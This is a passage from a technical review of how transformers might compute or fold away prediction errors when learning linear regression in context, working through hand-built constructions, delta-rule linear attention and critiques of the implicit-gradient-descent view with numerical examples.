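The folded network extends to any number of steps with one head per layer. Give each token a working copy v of its input and a prediction slot f, which starts at zero. The head's query vectors read v, while its keys and values read the original inputs and labels. Each layer makes two changes, both computed from the old v:

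v ← v − s Σ xᵢ(xᵢ·v)

f ← f + s Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·v)

In the example, v starts at 3 and falls to 1.2 after layer one, while f rises to 3.3. Layer two raises f to 4.62. The intermediate predictions therefore also match gradient descent, and every layer has the same weights, as in the explicit network. This network shrinks the query input and keeps the labels fixed, while the explicit network does the reverse.

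GD++, the variant that matched the deeper trained networks of von Oswald and colleagues, lies between the two. Each of its layers subtracts γ Σ xᵢ(xᵢ·x) from each input x, which is the update for v with γ in place of s. The same operation also updates the label slots. GD++ keeps no unmodified copy of the inputs, so its keys change along with its queries. Still, it does part of the computation on the inputs instead of the labels. A Neumann series expresses an inverse matrix as an infinite sum of powers, and von Oswald and colleagues compare this transformation to a heavily truncated one. The formula for q is also a Neumann series, cut off after k terms.

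Folding has a clear advantage when the network has a causal mask, as language models do. Under this mask, the explicit network predicts 5.16, but the folded network still predicts 4.62. The folded network's query token comes last, so it can attend to all the examples, and they contribute only their raw inputs and labels, which the mask cannot change.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, encountered this problem in networks that predict each element of a sequence from the earlier ones. They note that stacking gradient-step layers under a causal mask gives a biased algorithm, which they expect to be slower than ordinary gradient descent. Their Proposition 2 instead uses the layers to transform the inputs. As the number of layers grows, the current input s approaches (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹s, where the columns of S are the earlier inputs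 and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. One gradient step then gives the penalised least-squares solution. They chose the network's weights by hand, as a guide to what to look for in trained models. This is the closest published construction to the folded network, since almost all its layers transform the inputs.

The same paper proposes a new attention layer, the mesa-layer, that does the whole fit at once. It multiplies each query vector by the inverse matrix (Σ kkᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹, where the k are the keys, and leaves the values unchanged. The layer returns the least-squares solution for predicting the values from the keys without computing any errors. When a new token arrives, the layer updates the inverse with the Sherman–Morrison formula, a rule for adding one example to a matrix whose inverse is already known.

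### Solutions that take no gradient steps

Theorem 2 of Akyürek and colleagues builds ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights, from the same formula. The solution is w = (λI + C)⁻¹ Σ xᵢyᵢ. If A is the matrix so far and x is a new input, then

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)ᵀ / (1 + x·A⁻¹x)

The right-hand side needs only multiplication, addition, subtraction and one division, which they do with layer normalisation. Their proof is a list of 13 elementary operations for a single example. The network uses the label twice, multiplying it by x and later by A⁻¹x. No operation in the list subtracts a label from a prediction, whereas one step of their gradient-descent construction does.

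The network must be wider because a token needs room for d×d matrices. The size of the stream therefore grows with the square of the input dimension, while in their gradient-descent construction it grows linearly. Both constructions need more layers for each additional example.

With λ = 1 in the worked example, the matrix is a single number that goes from 1 to 2, 3 and then 7. The sum of the products of inputs and labels is 11, so the weight is 11/7 and the prediction is about 4.71. With λ = 8/7, the prediction is exactly 4.62, the same as after two gradient steps, and the two methods agree for any labels on these three inputs. The output 4.62 could therefore also come from a method that takes no gradient steps. The methods differ if the prompt contains only the first two examples. Two gradient steps then put a weight of 0.54 on each label, and ridge regression with λ = 8/7 puts 0.95.

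But knowing that a network performs ridge regression would not settle whether it uses an error. One can rewrite the update for a new example as

w ← w + A⁻¹x (y − w·x)

where A now includes the new example. With λ = 1, the first two examples give w = 1. The third example has a prediction of 2 and an error of 2, so the weight becomes 1 + (2/7)×2 = 11/7, as before. Theorem 2 avoids the error because of how it arranges the arithmetic, and another network could compute the same estimate with an error at every example.

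#### Newton's iteration

Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, built a linear-attention network that inverts C by repeating

X ← X(2I − CX)

until X is close to C⁻¹. It uses T layers for T repetitions and three others. One of these forms C, another computes xᵢ·Xu for every example, and the last multiplies the results by the labels and adds them up. The numbers xᵢ·Xu are the effective label weights. In most folded networks these weights exist only as attention scores, but here the network writes them down, one for each example.

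In the worked example, let X start at 0.1. One repetition gives 0.1×(2 − 0.6) = 0.14, so the label weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.84, the same as after two gradient steps. The next gives 0.1624, which corresponds to four steps, and each further repetition doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps. This shortcut is possible because C stays the same while the fit improves. The explicit network advances by one step per layer. The difference in depth is large for badly conditioned problems, where the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to the condition number, while the number of Newton repetitions grows with its logarithm.

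*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) gives a similar construction that uses one transformer layer per iteration, and the last five layers compute the prediction from the finished inverse. Some trained models also make predictions that resemble those of Newton's iteration, but this similarity can't show how the models process the labels internally.

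#### A closed form with one input variable

With one input variable and an intercept, the least-squares prediction is ȳ + b(u − x̄), where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the example inputs and labels, and the slope b is their covariance divided by the variance of the inputs. Hagiwara's two-layer network computes this directly. Layer one subtracts the averages from every token's input and label. In layer two, one head computes the covariance and another the variance, and layer normalisation divides the first by the second.

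This network gives a surprisingly mixed answer to the question of the error. Up to a common scale factor, its label slots for the example prompt are:

| | Example (1, 1) | Example (1, 2) | Example (2, 4) | Query (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After layer one | −1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 | −2.33 |
| After layer two | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −6.5 |

The prediction is 6.5 instead of 5.5 because the line no longer has to pass through the origin. The second row contains the residuals of a model that predicts the average label, 2.33, for every input. Layer two uses these residuals to compute the covariance, but the raw labels would give the same result because the centred inputs sum to zero. Only the query's −2.33 is needed, because it supplies the intercept. The last row contains the residuals of the least-squares line, and the output that Hagiwara built reads only the query's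 slot.

The effective label weights here are −0.5, −0.5 and 2. The first two are negative even though all the inputs are positive, so the prediction is very different from averaging the labels of similar examples.

Hagiwara set these weights by hand, then trained networks of the same size on prompts with 50 examples, using the least-squares prediction as the target and a penalty that pushes unneeded output weights towards zero. To test whether the trained networks also divided by the variance, he compared the spread in their layer normalisation with the variance of the inputs. The correlation between the reciprocals of these quantities was above 0.9 in two of ten runs. In the run he examined in detail, the output matched least squares almost perfectly, but the output layer also used the example tokens, which supplied most of the average label. They could not have done so if they held the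 same residuals as in the built network, because residuals from a line with an intercept sum to zero and the output layer weighted the 50 slots almost equally. Hagiwara attributes the difference to the many ways in which linear attention can represent one computation. That is reasonable for the predictions, but the difference means that the residuals in the built network's last row do not carry over to the trained one.

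An earlier version, described in Hagiwara's (2026) *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, has no mask, so the query affects the averages and the construction is accurate only for long prompts. Two of ten trained runs again had a correlation above 0.9, but the run with the lowest error had a correlation of only 0.51, and Hagiwara concluded that training must have found another method in that run. For comparison, he also built a three-layer network that performs two steps of gradient descent. One of its slots holds the centred label plus a multiple of the centred input, which with suitable coefficients is the residual after one step, and the third layer reads it. The closed-form construction does not need to store this residual.

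### What folding costs, and where it stops

Gradient descent with the error folded into the attention weights needs no more layers or heads than gradient descent with the error stored, but it needs wider tokens. The table compares the networks for d-dimensional inputs.

| Hand-built network | Layers | Heads per layer | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored residuals, k gradient steps | k | 1 | d + 1 |
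| Folded, k gradient steps | k | 1 | 2d + 2 |
| Newton's iteration (Giannou and colleagues) | T + 3 | 2 | 4d + 3 |
| Closed form, one input variable (Hagiwara) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A network of ordinary width easily has room for the second copy of the input that folding requires. The main model that Akyürek and colleagues trained had 512 numbers per token for eight-dimensional inputs, and the folded network would need 18 of them. But most of the linear-regression networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained had tokens of only ten input coordinates and one label. These networks have no room for a second copy and can only change the inputs in place, as GD++ does. They could not have implemented the exact folded network, so when one of them ends up close to the explicit construction, this is weaker evidence about wider networks than it seems.

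Folding also depends on the loss, because the unrolled formula relies on squared error making each gradient step linear in the labels. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two classes, the residual is the label minus a probability, and that probability is a nonlinear function of w·x. After one step w contains the labels, so from the second step on the residual depends on them nonlinearly. No attention weights computed from the inputs alone can reproduce the result.

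Giannou and colleagues also built a network for this case, and it again computes errors. With labels of 1 and −1, each step needs the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong class for each example. This probability times the label is exactly the residual when the classes are coded as 1 and 0. Their network approximates the probability with feed-forward layers and recomputes it at every step, because it depends on the weights fitted so far, which in turn depend on the labels.

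## Errors computed inside a layer and not kept

A network that recomputes its errors at every step, as Giannou and colleagues' network for logistic regression does, does not need to carry them to the next layer. It only needs to keep what it computes them from, usually the original labels and the weights fitted so far. Each error then exists only within a single operation, as a value vector, an attention score or a term in the update of a recurrent state, depending on the design.

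### Starting from weights other than zero

The mildest case comes from Proposition 1. The version described so far starts gradient descent from zero weights, but von Oswald and colleagues give a general version in their appendix that starts from any weights W₀. The value matrix contains these weights, so they are the same for every prompt. The value vector of example i becomes W₀·xᵢ − yᵢ, the starting model's residual with its sign reversed. The query's slot has to start at −W₀·u instead of zero.

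With W₀ = 1 and s = 0.1, two layers process the worked example as follows.

| | Example (1, 1) | Example (1, 2) | Example (2, 4) | Query, input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label slot at the start | 1 | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| Value in layer one | 0 | −1 | −2 | masked |
| Label slot after layer one | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −4.5 |
| Value in layer two | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | masked |
| Label slot after layer two | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −5.1 |
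| Residual after two steps | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | none |

Layer one raises the weight from 1 to 1.5 and layer two raises it to 1.7, exactly as gradient descent would. But each layer subtracts from the slots only the change in the prediction. After layer one, the first example's slot holds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the current model's residual is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. At every depth, each slot equals the residual plus the starting model's prediction, W₀·xᵢ.

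Layer two still takes the correct step because its value matrix brings in W₀·xᵢ again. The residual therefore exists as a value vector only while the layer multiplies it by the scores and adds up the results. The stream holds the label minus the change in the prediction.

Cheng and colleagues' identity is consistent with this because it assumed that the query's slot starts at zero. With the new starting value, the identity gains an extra term, W₀·xᵢ.

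Subtracting W₀·xᵢ from the labels once, before layer one, and using the original matrices of Proposition 1 turns this network back into one that stores its errors. The slots then start at 0, 1 and 2, every slot holds a true residual, and the predictions are still 4.5 and 5.1. The two networks differ only in where the subtraction happens. A linear probe that reads the whole token could recover the residual from either network, because the token also holds the input.

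The mask matters more here than it did with zero weights. Without it, the query token's own value in layer one would be 3 − (−3) = 6, and the prediction would be −0.9 instead of 4.5. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that dropping the mask amounts to assuming W₀ ≈ 0. They found that this assumption held in their trained networks when the attention weights started small, so their experiments include no example of the general case. This is unsurprising because they drew the true weights symmetrically around zero, which makes zero as good a starting guess as any.

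### The error as an attention score

In Proposition 1, the scores compare inputs and the values carry errors. In *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the error is instead the score, and the value is the input that the error multiplies.

Each token holds an input, a label, a copy of the current weight estimate w, the constant 1 and a marker that separates examples from the query. Every token has the same copy of w, which starts at zero. The attention uses ReLU in place of softmax and divides by the number of tokens. A head builds its query vector from w and the constant, and its keys from the inputs and labels, so its score for example j is

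ReLU(a w·xⱼ + b yⱼ + d)

for some constants a, b and d. The value is a multiple of xⱼ, and the layer adds the result to w. The marker replaces the mask: it puts a large negative number into the score for the query token, which ReLU turns into zero.

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared error this is w·xⱼ − yⱼ, the residual with its sign reversed. ReLU cannot return a negative number, so the construction uses two heads, and their scores combine as

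w·x − y = 2 ReLU((w·x − y)/2) − 2 ReLU((y − w·x)/2)

The first head is active on examples whose prediction is too high, and the second on those whose prediction is too low. In the second layer of the worked example, w is 1.1. The first head's scores are 0.05, 0 and 0, and the second head's are 0, 0.45 and 0.9. Multiplied by the inputs and the step size, the first head's scores lower w by 0.01 and the second head's raise it by 0.45, which gives the correct new estimate of 1.54.

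The layer outputs only the new w. The labels remain 1, 2 and 4, and the next layer recomputes the residuals from the labels, the inputs and the new weights. Each error exists only while queries are compared with keys, and the layer computes it four times in parallel, once for each token's copy of w. Neither head's attention pattern contains the whole error, so recovering it requires combining the two heads.

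After k steps, one more layer computes the prediction. Its two heads take the inner product of w with each token's input and add it to that token's label slot. The query's slot started at zero, so it now holds the prediction, 4.62. The examples' slots hold 2.54, 3.54 and 7.08, each of which is a label plus a prediction, not a residual.

This design is about as large as the folded network. Each token needs 2d + 3 numbers, one more than that network needs, and k steps take k + 1 layers. The design also works with a causal mask, for the same reason as the folded network. Bai and colleagues note that the last token can store the successive weight estimates in its spare coordinates.

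Unlike folding, the construction can handle losses other than squared error with more heads, because a sum of enough ReLU terms can approximate any reasonably smooth derivative. For logistic regression, the scores of many heads add up to the derivative, whereas Giannou and colleagues' network relies on feed-forward layers. Two heads are exact for squared error, but for other losses the number of heads grows roughly with one over the square of the permitted approximation error. A penalty on large weights takes one more head, which has a constant score and subtracts a multiple of w.

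#### Where the same authors do store the error

Bai and colleagues also built a transformer that trains a small neural network in context, and this one writes the error into the stream. The small network predicts Σ uₖ r(vₖ·x), where r is a nonlinear function and the uₖ and vₖ are the weights to be fitted. Each gradient step takes two transformer layers:

1. Attention in the first layer computes the small network's prediction for every token and writes it to a spare slot.
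2. The feed-forward part of that layer compares the prediction with the label and writes the loss derivative g to another slot. For the query, g is zero.
3. Attention in the second layer reads g, computes the gradient and updates the weights.

At the end of the second layer both slots are zero again, ready for the next step.

The second layer uses g in two ways. For the output weights uₖ, g is part of the value and r(vₖ·x) supplies the score. For the inner weights vₖ, g is part of the key and the input is the value, as in the linear construction.

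The error goes through the stream here because one round of attention does not provide enough nonlinear operations in sequence to compute and use it. The error is a function of a sum over all the hidden units, and it must then multiply a different nonlinear factor for each unit. In the linear model, the error only has to multiply the input, which attention does by multiplying scores by values.

For squared error, then, this is an explicit solution in which the error lasts only from one layer to the next. As in Akyürek and colleagues' construction, the error has its own slot and the label is unchanged.

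### Weights written out as tokens

The layers in Bai and colleagues' construction all perform the same operation, so a single layer run repeatedly could replace them. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) built and trained such a network in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*. In chain of thought, a language model generates intermediate steps before its answer. Here each step is a weight vector, and the task is to output the weights themselves, with no query input.

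The prompt consists of example tokens (x, y, 0, 0) and one weight token (0, 0, w, 1), where w starts at zero. The network is one layer of linear attention. Its combined key and query matrix multiplies the example's input by w, and multiplies the label by −1 and by the constant 1 in the weight token. The score is therefore w·xⱼ − yⱼ. The values are the inputs times −η, and the layer divides by the number of examples. The last token's output is

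w − s Σ (w·xⱼ − yⱼ) xⱼ

which is the next weight estimate. The network appends it to the sequence as a new token and runs again. One head is enough because linear attention allows negative scores.

After two passes on the worked example, the sequence contains the original examples and the weights 0, 1.1 and 1.54, but not the errors. Each set of errors exists only during the pass that uses it to compute a new weight token, so a reader would have to recalculate the errors from the examples and weights. The reinforcement learning network described earlier, which appends weight tokens, also keeps its temporal-difference errors only for the pass that uses them.

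Recomputing the errors from the original labels can shrink earlier mistakes. If the network appended 1.2 instead of 1.1, the next estimate would be 1.58 instead of 1.54, so the mistake would shrink from 0.1 to 0.04. In a network that stores residuals in its label slots, a mistake in a slot acts like a changed label, and later layers can't undo it because they no longer have the original label.

Huang and colleagues proved that repeating the gradient step through chain of thought can reduce the loss. Without chain of thought, the best network of this kind takes one gradient step from zero, and its loss is at least of order d²/n for n examples in d dimensions. With a number of chain-of-thought steps proportional to log d, and slightly more examples than dimensions, the loss can be polynomially small in d.

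Huang and colleagues also proved that training finds a network close to the constructed one, under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). This is weak evidence that networks learn to compute errors without being set up to do so. The training targets were the successive estimates of gradient descent, with the true weights as the last target, and the matrices started at zero except in the blocks the construction uses. Most importantly, the entry that subtracts the label was fixed at −1 throughout training, because rescaling the matrices would otherwise produce many equivalent optima.

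Training did have to find the prediction part of the error. The part of the score that multiplies w by the input started at no more than half its correct size, so early in training the score was roughly the label subtracted from half the prediction. Training then brought that part close to its correct size. The trained network also works for more steps than it was trained on and for inputs with moderately different variances, as one would expect if it had learned a general update rule.

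### The delta rule in linear attention

In the designs so far, each attention output is a sum over all the examples at once. Linear attention with a causal mask can also work through a sequence one token at a time, which saves time and memory on long inputs. For this it keeps a matrix S, called the state, which holds what the layer needs from all earlier tokens. For a token with key k and value v, the standard update is

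S ← S + vkᵀ

and a query q reads out Sq. The product vkᵀ is a matrix that returns a multiple of v when it multiplies a key similar to k. Nothing in the update compares v with what S already holds.

The delta rule adds this comparison:

S ← S + β (v − Sk) kᵀ

The state currently returns Sk for the key k, so v − Sk is a residual with the value vector v as the label. The factor β controls the size of the correction. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), the rule goes back to Widrow and Hoff in 1960. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber brought it into linear attention in 2021. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), a follow-up, attributes the change to the limited storage capacity of a purely additive state. In that version, the network computes β for each token.

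The first two examples in the prompt have the same key, 1, and the values 1 and 2. With β = 1, the additive update leaves S at 3, which is neither value. Under the delta rule, S goes to 1 and then to 1 + (2 − 1) = 2, so the new value replaces the old one. Writing the second pair again would change nothing.

The additive update and the delta rule are both gradient steps, but on different losses. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (Lai, Kang and colleagues, 2025) derives the additive update from the loss −(Sk)·v, which measures only the agreement between Sk and v. The delta rule follows from half the squared length of Sk − v, which *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) calls the instantaneous squared error because it covers only the current token.

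With β = 0.1 and all three examples, the state takes the same sequence of values as the weights in Akyürek and colleagues' construction, which also processes one example per step. The prediction for the query is again about 2.92. Their network stores the error in a coordinate of the stream, while the delta rule computes it inside the state update and discards it once the next state is ready. The state keeps the combined effect of all the errors, but the individual errors cannot be recovered from it.

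#### The same update without an error

Multiplying out the brackets gives another form of the rule:

S ← S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

This update erases part of the state and then writes the new value, without subtracting a prediction from v. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes the erasing part as the transition matrix of a linear recurrent network. This matrix depends on the keys and β but not on the values.

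The whole computation therefore reduces to a weighted sum of the labels. In the worked example, the effective label weights are 0.162, 0.18 and 0.6, and 0.162×1 + 0.18×2 + 0.6×4 gives the same 2.92. The earlier labels have smaller weights because later keys have partly erased them. So a layer can follow the delta rule exactly without its code ever computing the error v − Sk, and the formula alone does not show whether a given implementation computes it.

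#### Later designs

Linear-attention models since 2024 differ in whether they include the error term. The table gives simplified updates based on Lai and colleagues' comparison. The factor α lets old content fade.

| Design | State update | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S ← S + vkᵀ | none |
| Mamba-2 | S ← αS + vkᵀ | none |
| DeltaNet | S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ | v − Sk |
| Gated DeltaNet | S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ | v − αSk |
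| Residual Linear Attention | S ← S + vkᵀ and R ← R + (v − Sk)kᵀ | v − Sk, added up in R |

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) makes the same distinction: Mamba-2 and its successor Mamba-3 never subtract a current read from the state, while the DeltaNet family writes the target minus the current read. Its own design erases and writes along separate directions, so the error compares the new target with content read along one direction, and the correction is written along another. *Dual DeltaNet* (2026) also lists Kimi Delta Attention, in which different parts of the state fade at different rates.

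Lai and colleagues' own design, Residual Linear Attention, keeps the error long enough to pass it from one operation to another. Its main state S is purely additive. A second state R adds up the errors of S, each multiplied by its key, and the output combines reads from both states. Their code slightly modifies a routine for ordinary linear attention so that it returns the residual along with its usual output, and a second pass can then fit the residual. R again keeps only a total, not the individual errors.

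They also clip each component of the error to between −1 and 1 in their main experiments, to keep large errors from destabilising R. With β = 0.1, the third example's error is about 3.4, which clipping reduces to 1. Raising the third label from 4 to 5 would not change what R receives from that example, whereas raising it from 1 to 1.5 would. No set of weights that depends only on the keys can reproduce this, so folding is not possible here and the layer has to form the error.

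Lai and colleagues trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. Adding the second state improved text prediction over otherwise similar models, with both the additive update and the delta rule. So an explicit error seems useful in language modelling. However, the error concerns the layer's own value vectors, which are learned in training. The designers built the subtraction into the architecture, and the results don't show that a trained model uses it to fit examples in its prompt.

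## The view that the error is only the analyst's description

Residual Linear Attention computes an error, because its designers wrote the subtraction into the code. An ordinary attention layer has no such line, so the claim that it learns from errors often rests on the fact that its output has the same form as the change a gradient step makes to a prediction. On the deflationary view, this match shows only that an analyst can describe the layer as learning from an error. It leaves open whether any number in the network is an error.

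The view is strongest for pretrained language models, where the claims are most ambitious and nobody knows in advance what the value vectors contain.

### Value vectors as error signals

In the best-known claim of this kind, Dai, Sun and colleagues proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) that in-context learning is implicit finetuning. Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on new examples.

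Their derivation starts from a linear layer with weight matrix W₀, which gradient descent trains on inputs xᵢ. For each input, backpropagation (the usual procedure for computing gradients) supplies an error signal eᵢ, which is minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Training adds the outer product eᵢxᵢᵀ, a matrix, to the weights. For a new input x, the trained layer therefore returns

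W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The sum is linear attention, with x as the query, the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

Dai and colleagues then run the derivation backwards. They take an attention head, leave out the softmax and the scaling factor, and separate the tokens of the test question from those of the examples in the prompt. The question's tokens contribute what the head would return without any examples. The examples add

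Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The matrix in brackets is in the same position as the weight update in the first formula, and the value vectors are in the position of the error signals. Dai and colleagues regard the value vectors "by analogy" as "meta-gradients".

The conclusion depends on the analogy between the value vectors vᵢ and the errors eᵢ. Each eᵢ is an error because backpropagation computes it from a loss that compares the network's output with a target. But vᵢ is just the value matrix times the token's vector, and the derivation works for any value matrix, including a random one. Leaving out the softmax matters too, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. With softmax, the examples also take attention away from the question's own tokens, so the output no longer splits into the old output plus an update.

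### The same reading for any values at all

Dai and colleagues took their starting formula from *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022), which separates two results. Proposition 1 shows that multiplying a query by any matrix that is a sum of outer products vᵢkᵢᵀ gives the same result as linear attention with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ. It involves no training, loss or target. The corollary adds the premise that gradient descent produced the matrix, and only then are the values error signals. A matrix trained by gradient descent can therefore be rewritten as attention, but starting from attention gives only Proposition 1, without showing that the values are error signals.

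To see which training examples a network draws on when it processes a test input, Irie and colleagues treat the layer as a memory of every training input and its error signal. The values in that memory are errors because backpropagation computed them during training. Values with the same place in the same formula can therefore be errors in one system and not in another, depending on how the system got them.

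They also remark that a weight matrix can be decomposed into keys and values in more than one way. In the second gradient step of the worked example, multiplying the residuals −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8 by the inputs 1, 1 and 2 and adding the products gives 4.4. Multiplying the raw labels 1, 2 and 4 by the shrunken inputs 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 and adding the products also gives 4.4, so the update is the same, although only the first sum contains errors.

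An analyst can find labels to fit any values. Suppose the current weight is 1.1, so that the predictions for the three examples are 1.1, 1.1 and 2.2, and an attention layer has the arbitrary values 5, −3 and 1. With s = 0.1, the layer changes the weight by 0.1×(5 − 3 + 2) = 0.4. This is exactly a gradient step on squared error if the labels are 6.1, −1.9 and 3.2, which are the predictions plus the values. The layer has made no comparison, and these labels do not appear in the prompt because the analyst worked them out backwards from the update.

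Gradient descent is also easier to fit to a network when the analyst can choose the loss. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proved that a wide class of learning rules, those that improve some measure of performance over a given time window, are natural gradient descent for a suitable loss and metric. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix, the metric, before taking the step. With a single weight the metric is a positive number, so it only rescales the step. In the worked example, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives the weight 11/7, and so does one gradient step from zero with s = 1/7. It is therefore unsurprising that some form of gradient descent describes a network that improves its predictions. The description is informative when the loss, the targets and the step size are fixed before anyone looks at the network.

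### Context as a change to the next layer's weights

More recent work analyzes the feed-forward network after the attention layer, rather than the attention layer itself. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that the context in a prompt has the same effect on this network's output as a change to its first weight matrix. The result holds for softmax attention, and even when a recurrent layer replaces the attention layer.

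Let f be the attention layer's output for the last token without the context, and g its output with the context. The feed-forward network first multiplies its input by a matrix W. One can get Wg from f by using W + ΔW, where

ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖²

Multiplying ΔW by f gives the missing term, W(g − f), because fᵀf cancels against ‖f‖². ΔW has rank one because it is the outer product of a column and a row.

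Let W = (2, 1), and let the attention output be f = (3, 4) without the context and g = (5, 4) with it. The product with W is then 10 without the context and 14 with it. The formula gives ΔW = (0.48, 0.64), and the updated weights (2.48, 1.64) times f also give 14. The change (4/3, 0) would give 14 too. The update is also specific to one query. If another token has the attention output (4, −3) without context, the same ΔW adds 0.48×4 − 0.64×3 = 0, so the update has no effect on that token. Every query therefore needs its own weights, whereas ordinary training produces one set for all inputs.

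Dherin and colleagues go on to describe the context as gradient descent. They add its tokens one at a time, which gives a sequence of weight matrices, and write each change as a gradient step with the learning rate 1/‖f‖². The loss at step i is

Lᵢ(W) = trace(ΔᵢᵀW)

which means multiplying each entry of W by the matching entry of a matrix Δᵢ and adding up. Apart from a sign and a factor, Δᵢ is the change in weights that the next token brings about.

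This loss has no target and, because it is linear in W, no minimum. Its gradient is Δᵢ whatever the current weights are. In regression, the steps shrink as the predictions approach the labels, but here a step is small only if the next token hardly changes the attention output. Any sequence can be described as gradient descent in this way. For example, a record of daily temperatures qualifies if each day's loss is defined as the temperature times the negative of the change to the next day.

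The experiments do not establish that the weight changes are gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues trained single-block transformers on in-context regression and found that the loss with the context matched the loss with the altered weights and no context, as the identity requires. They also found, over 100 trials, that the weight changes vanish as the context grows, as they expected of converging gradient descent. But the changes to a plain average over the examples would also vanish, since each new example moves it less. They then finetuned the feed-forward matrix on the examples one at a time, and the test loss fell much as it did with the implicit updates. It would probably fall for any method that makes sensible use of more examples.

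*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extends the identity to every token position, to blocks beyond the first, and to the skip connections and layer normalisation of standard transformers. With skip connections, a bias vector must change along with the matrix. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the result on five-block transformers trained on regression. Their general formula is the one above with f and g as the full inputs to the feed-forward network, and it works for any two vectors, provided f is not zero. They give no loss or target for the update. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar exact equivalence for a block modelled on Google's Gemma, with changes to two matrices and a vector.

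Innocenti and Achour also found no consistent alignment between different blocks' updates for the last token. This is weak evidence against a step-by-step learning process, because each block has its own feed-forward weights and the updates need not align even if such a process is taking place.

These identities are correct, and more general than anything proved about linear attention. Because they are so general, they hold whether or not the attention layer has put a residual into g, the output with the context, so they can't settle whether the error is only in the analyst's description. ΔW can be written down only once g is known, so any residual in g also affects ΔW.

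### Evidence from pretrained language models

Besides their algebraic argument, Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with finetuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. The finetuning used the same examples as the prompt, in the same order, for one pass, and changed only the key and value matrices. Three of the four properties they list as shared by the two processes (the same examples, the same order, an effect only through keys and values) follow from this set-up. The fourth is the gradient-descent interpretation itself.

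In-context learning correctly answered about 86% of the questions that finetuning had corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger. The two processes also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger, against about zero for random changes. But their task accuracy differed widely. With the same examples, the smaller model reached 92.7% on the SST2 sentiment dataset by in-context learning and 73.9% by finetuning. Two procedures that both improve a model will probably resemble each other more than either resembles random changes, whatever the mechanism.

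Dai and colleagues also added a moving average of past value vectors to the attention output, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take this as support for their reading, but note that the change also makes attention favour recent tokens, which was already known to help language models.

#### The untrained baseline

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison and found two faults, one of them in the similarity score. Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose z is the output without examples, and two unrelated random vectors r and r′, each with a squared length three times that of z, are added to it separately. Both sums are twice as long as z, so after scaling and subtraction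 the two "updates" point along r − z and r′ − z. Because they share the −z, their cosine similarity is 1/4. Pure noise of this size therefore scores higher than the averages of 0.186 and 0.225.

The other fault is the choice of baseline. Deutch and colleagues ran the same test on an untrained transformer, which cannot learn in context. They used unscaled outputs and compared changes in the attention scores, whereas Dai and colleagues had compared the scores themselves.

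| Similarity between in-context learning and finetuning | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, untrained model | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention scores, trained model | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention scores, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

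The untrained model does as well as the trained model or better on attention outputs for four of the five datasets. The results for attention scores are more mixed, with the trained model clearly ahead on SST5 and Subj. Still, most of this similarity does not come from having learned to learn in context.

Another reason to doubt that a forward pass imitates finetuning is that a layer's output depends only on the layers before it, while the gradient for its weights also depends on the layers after it. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of finetuning that avoids this conflict by training each layer on the prediction read off at that depth. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores. They call these similarities low and could not rule out that the gain came from larger updates.

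#### Can simulate, or does simulate

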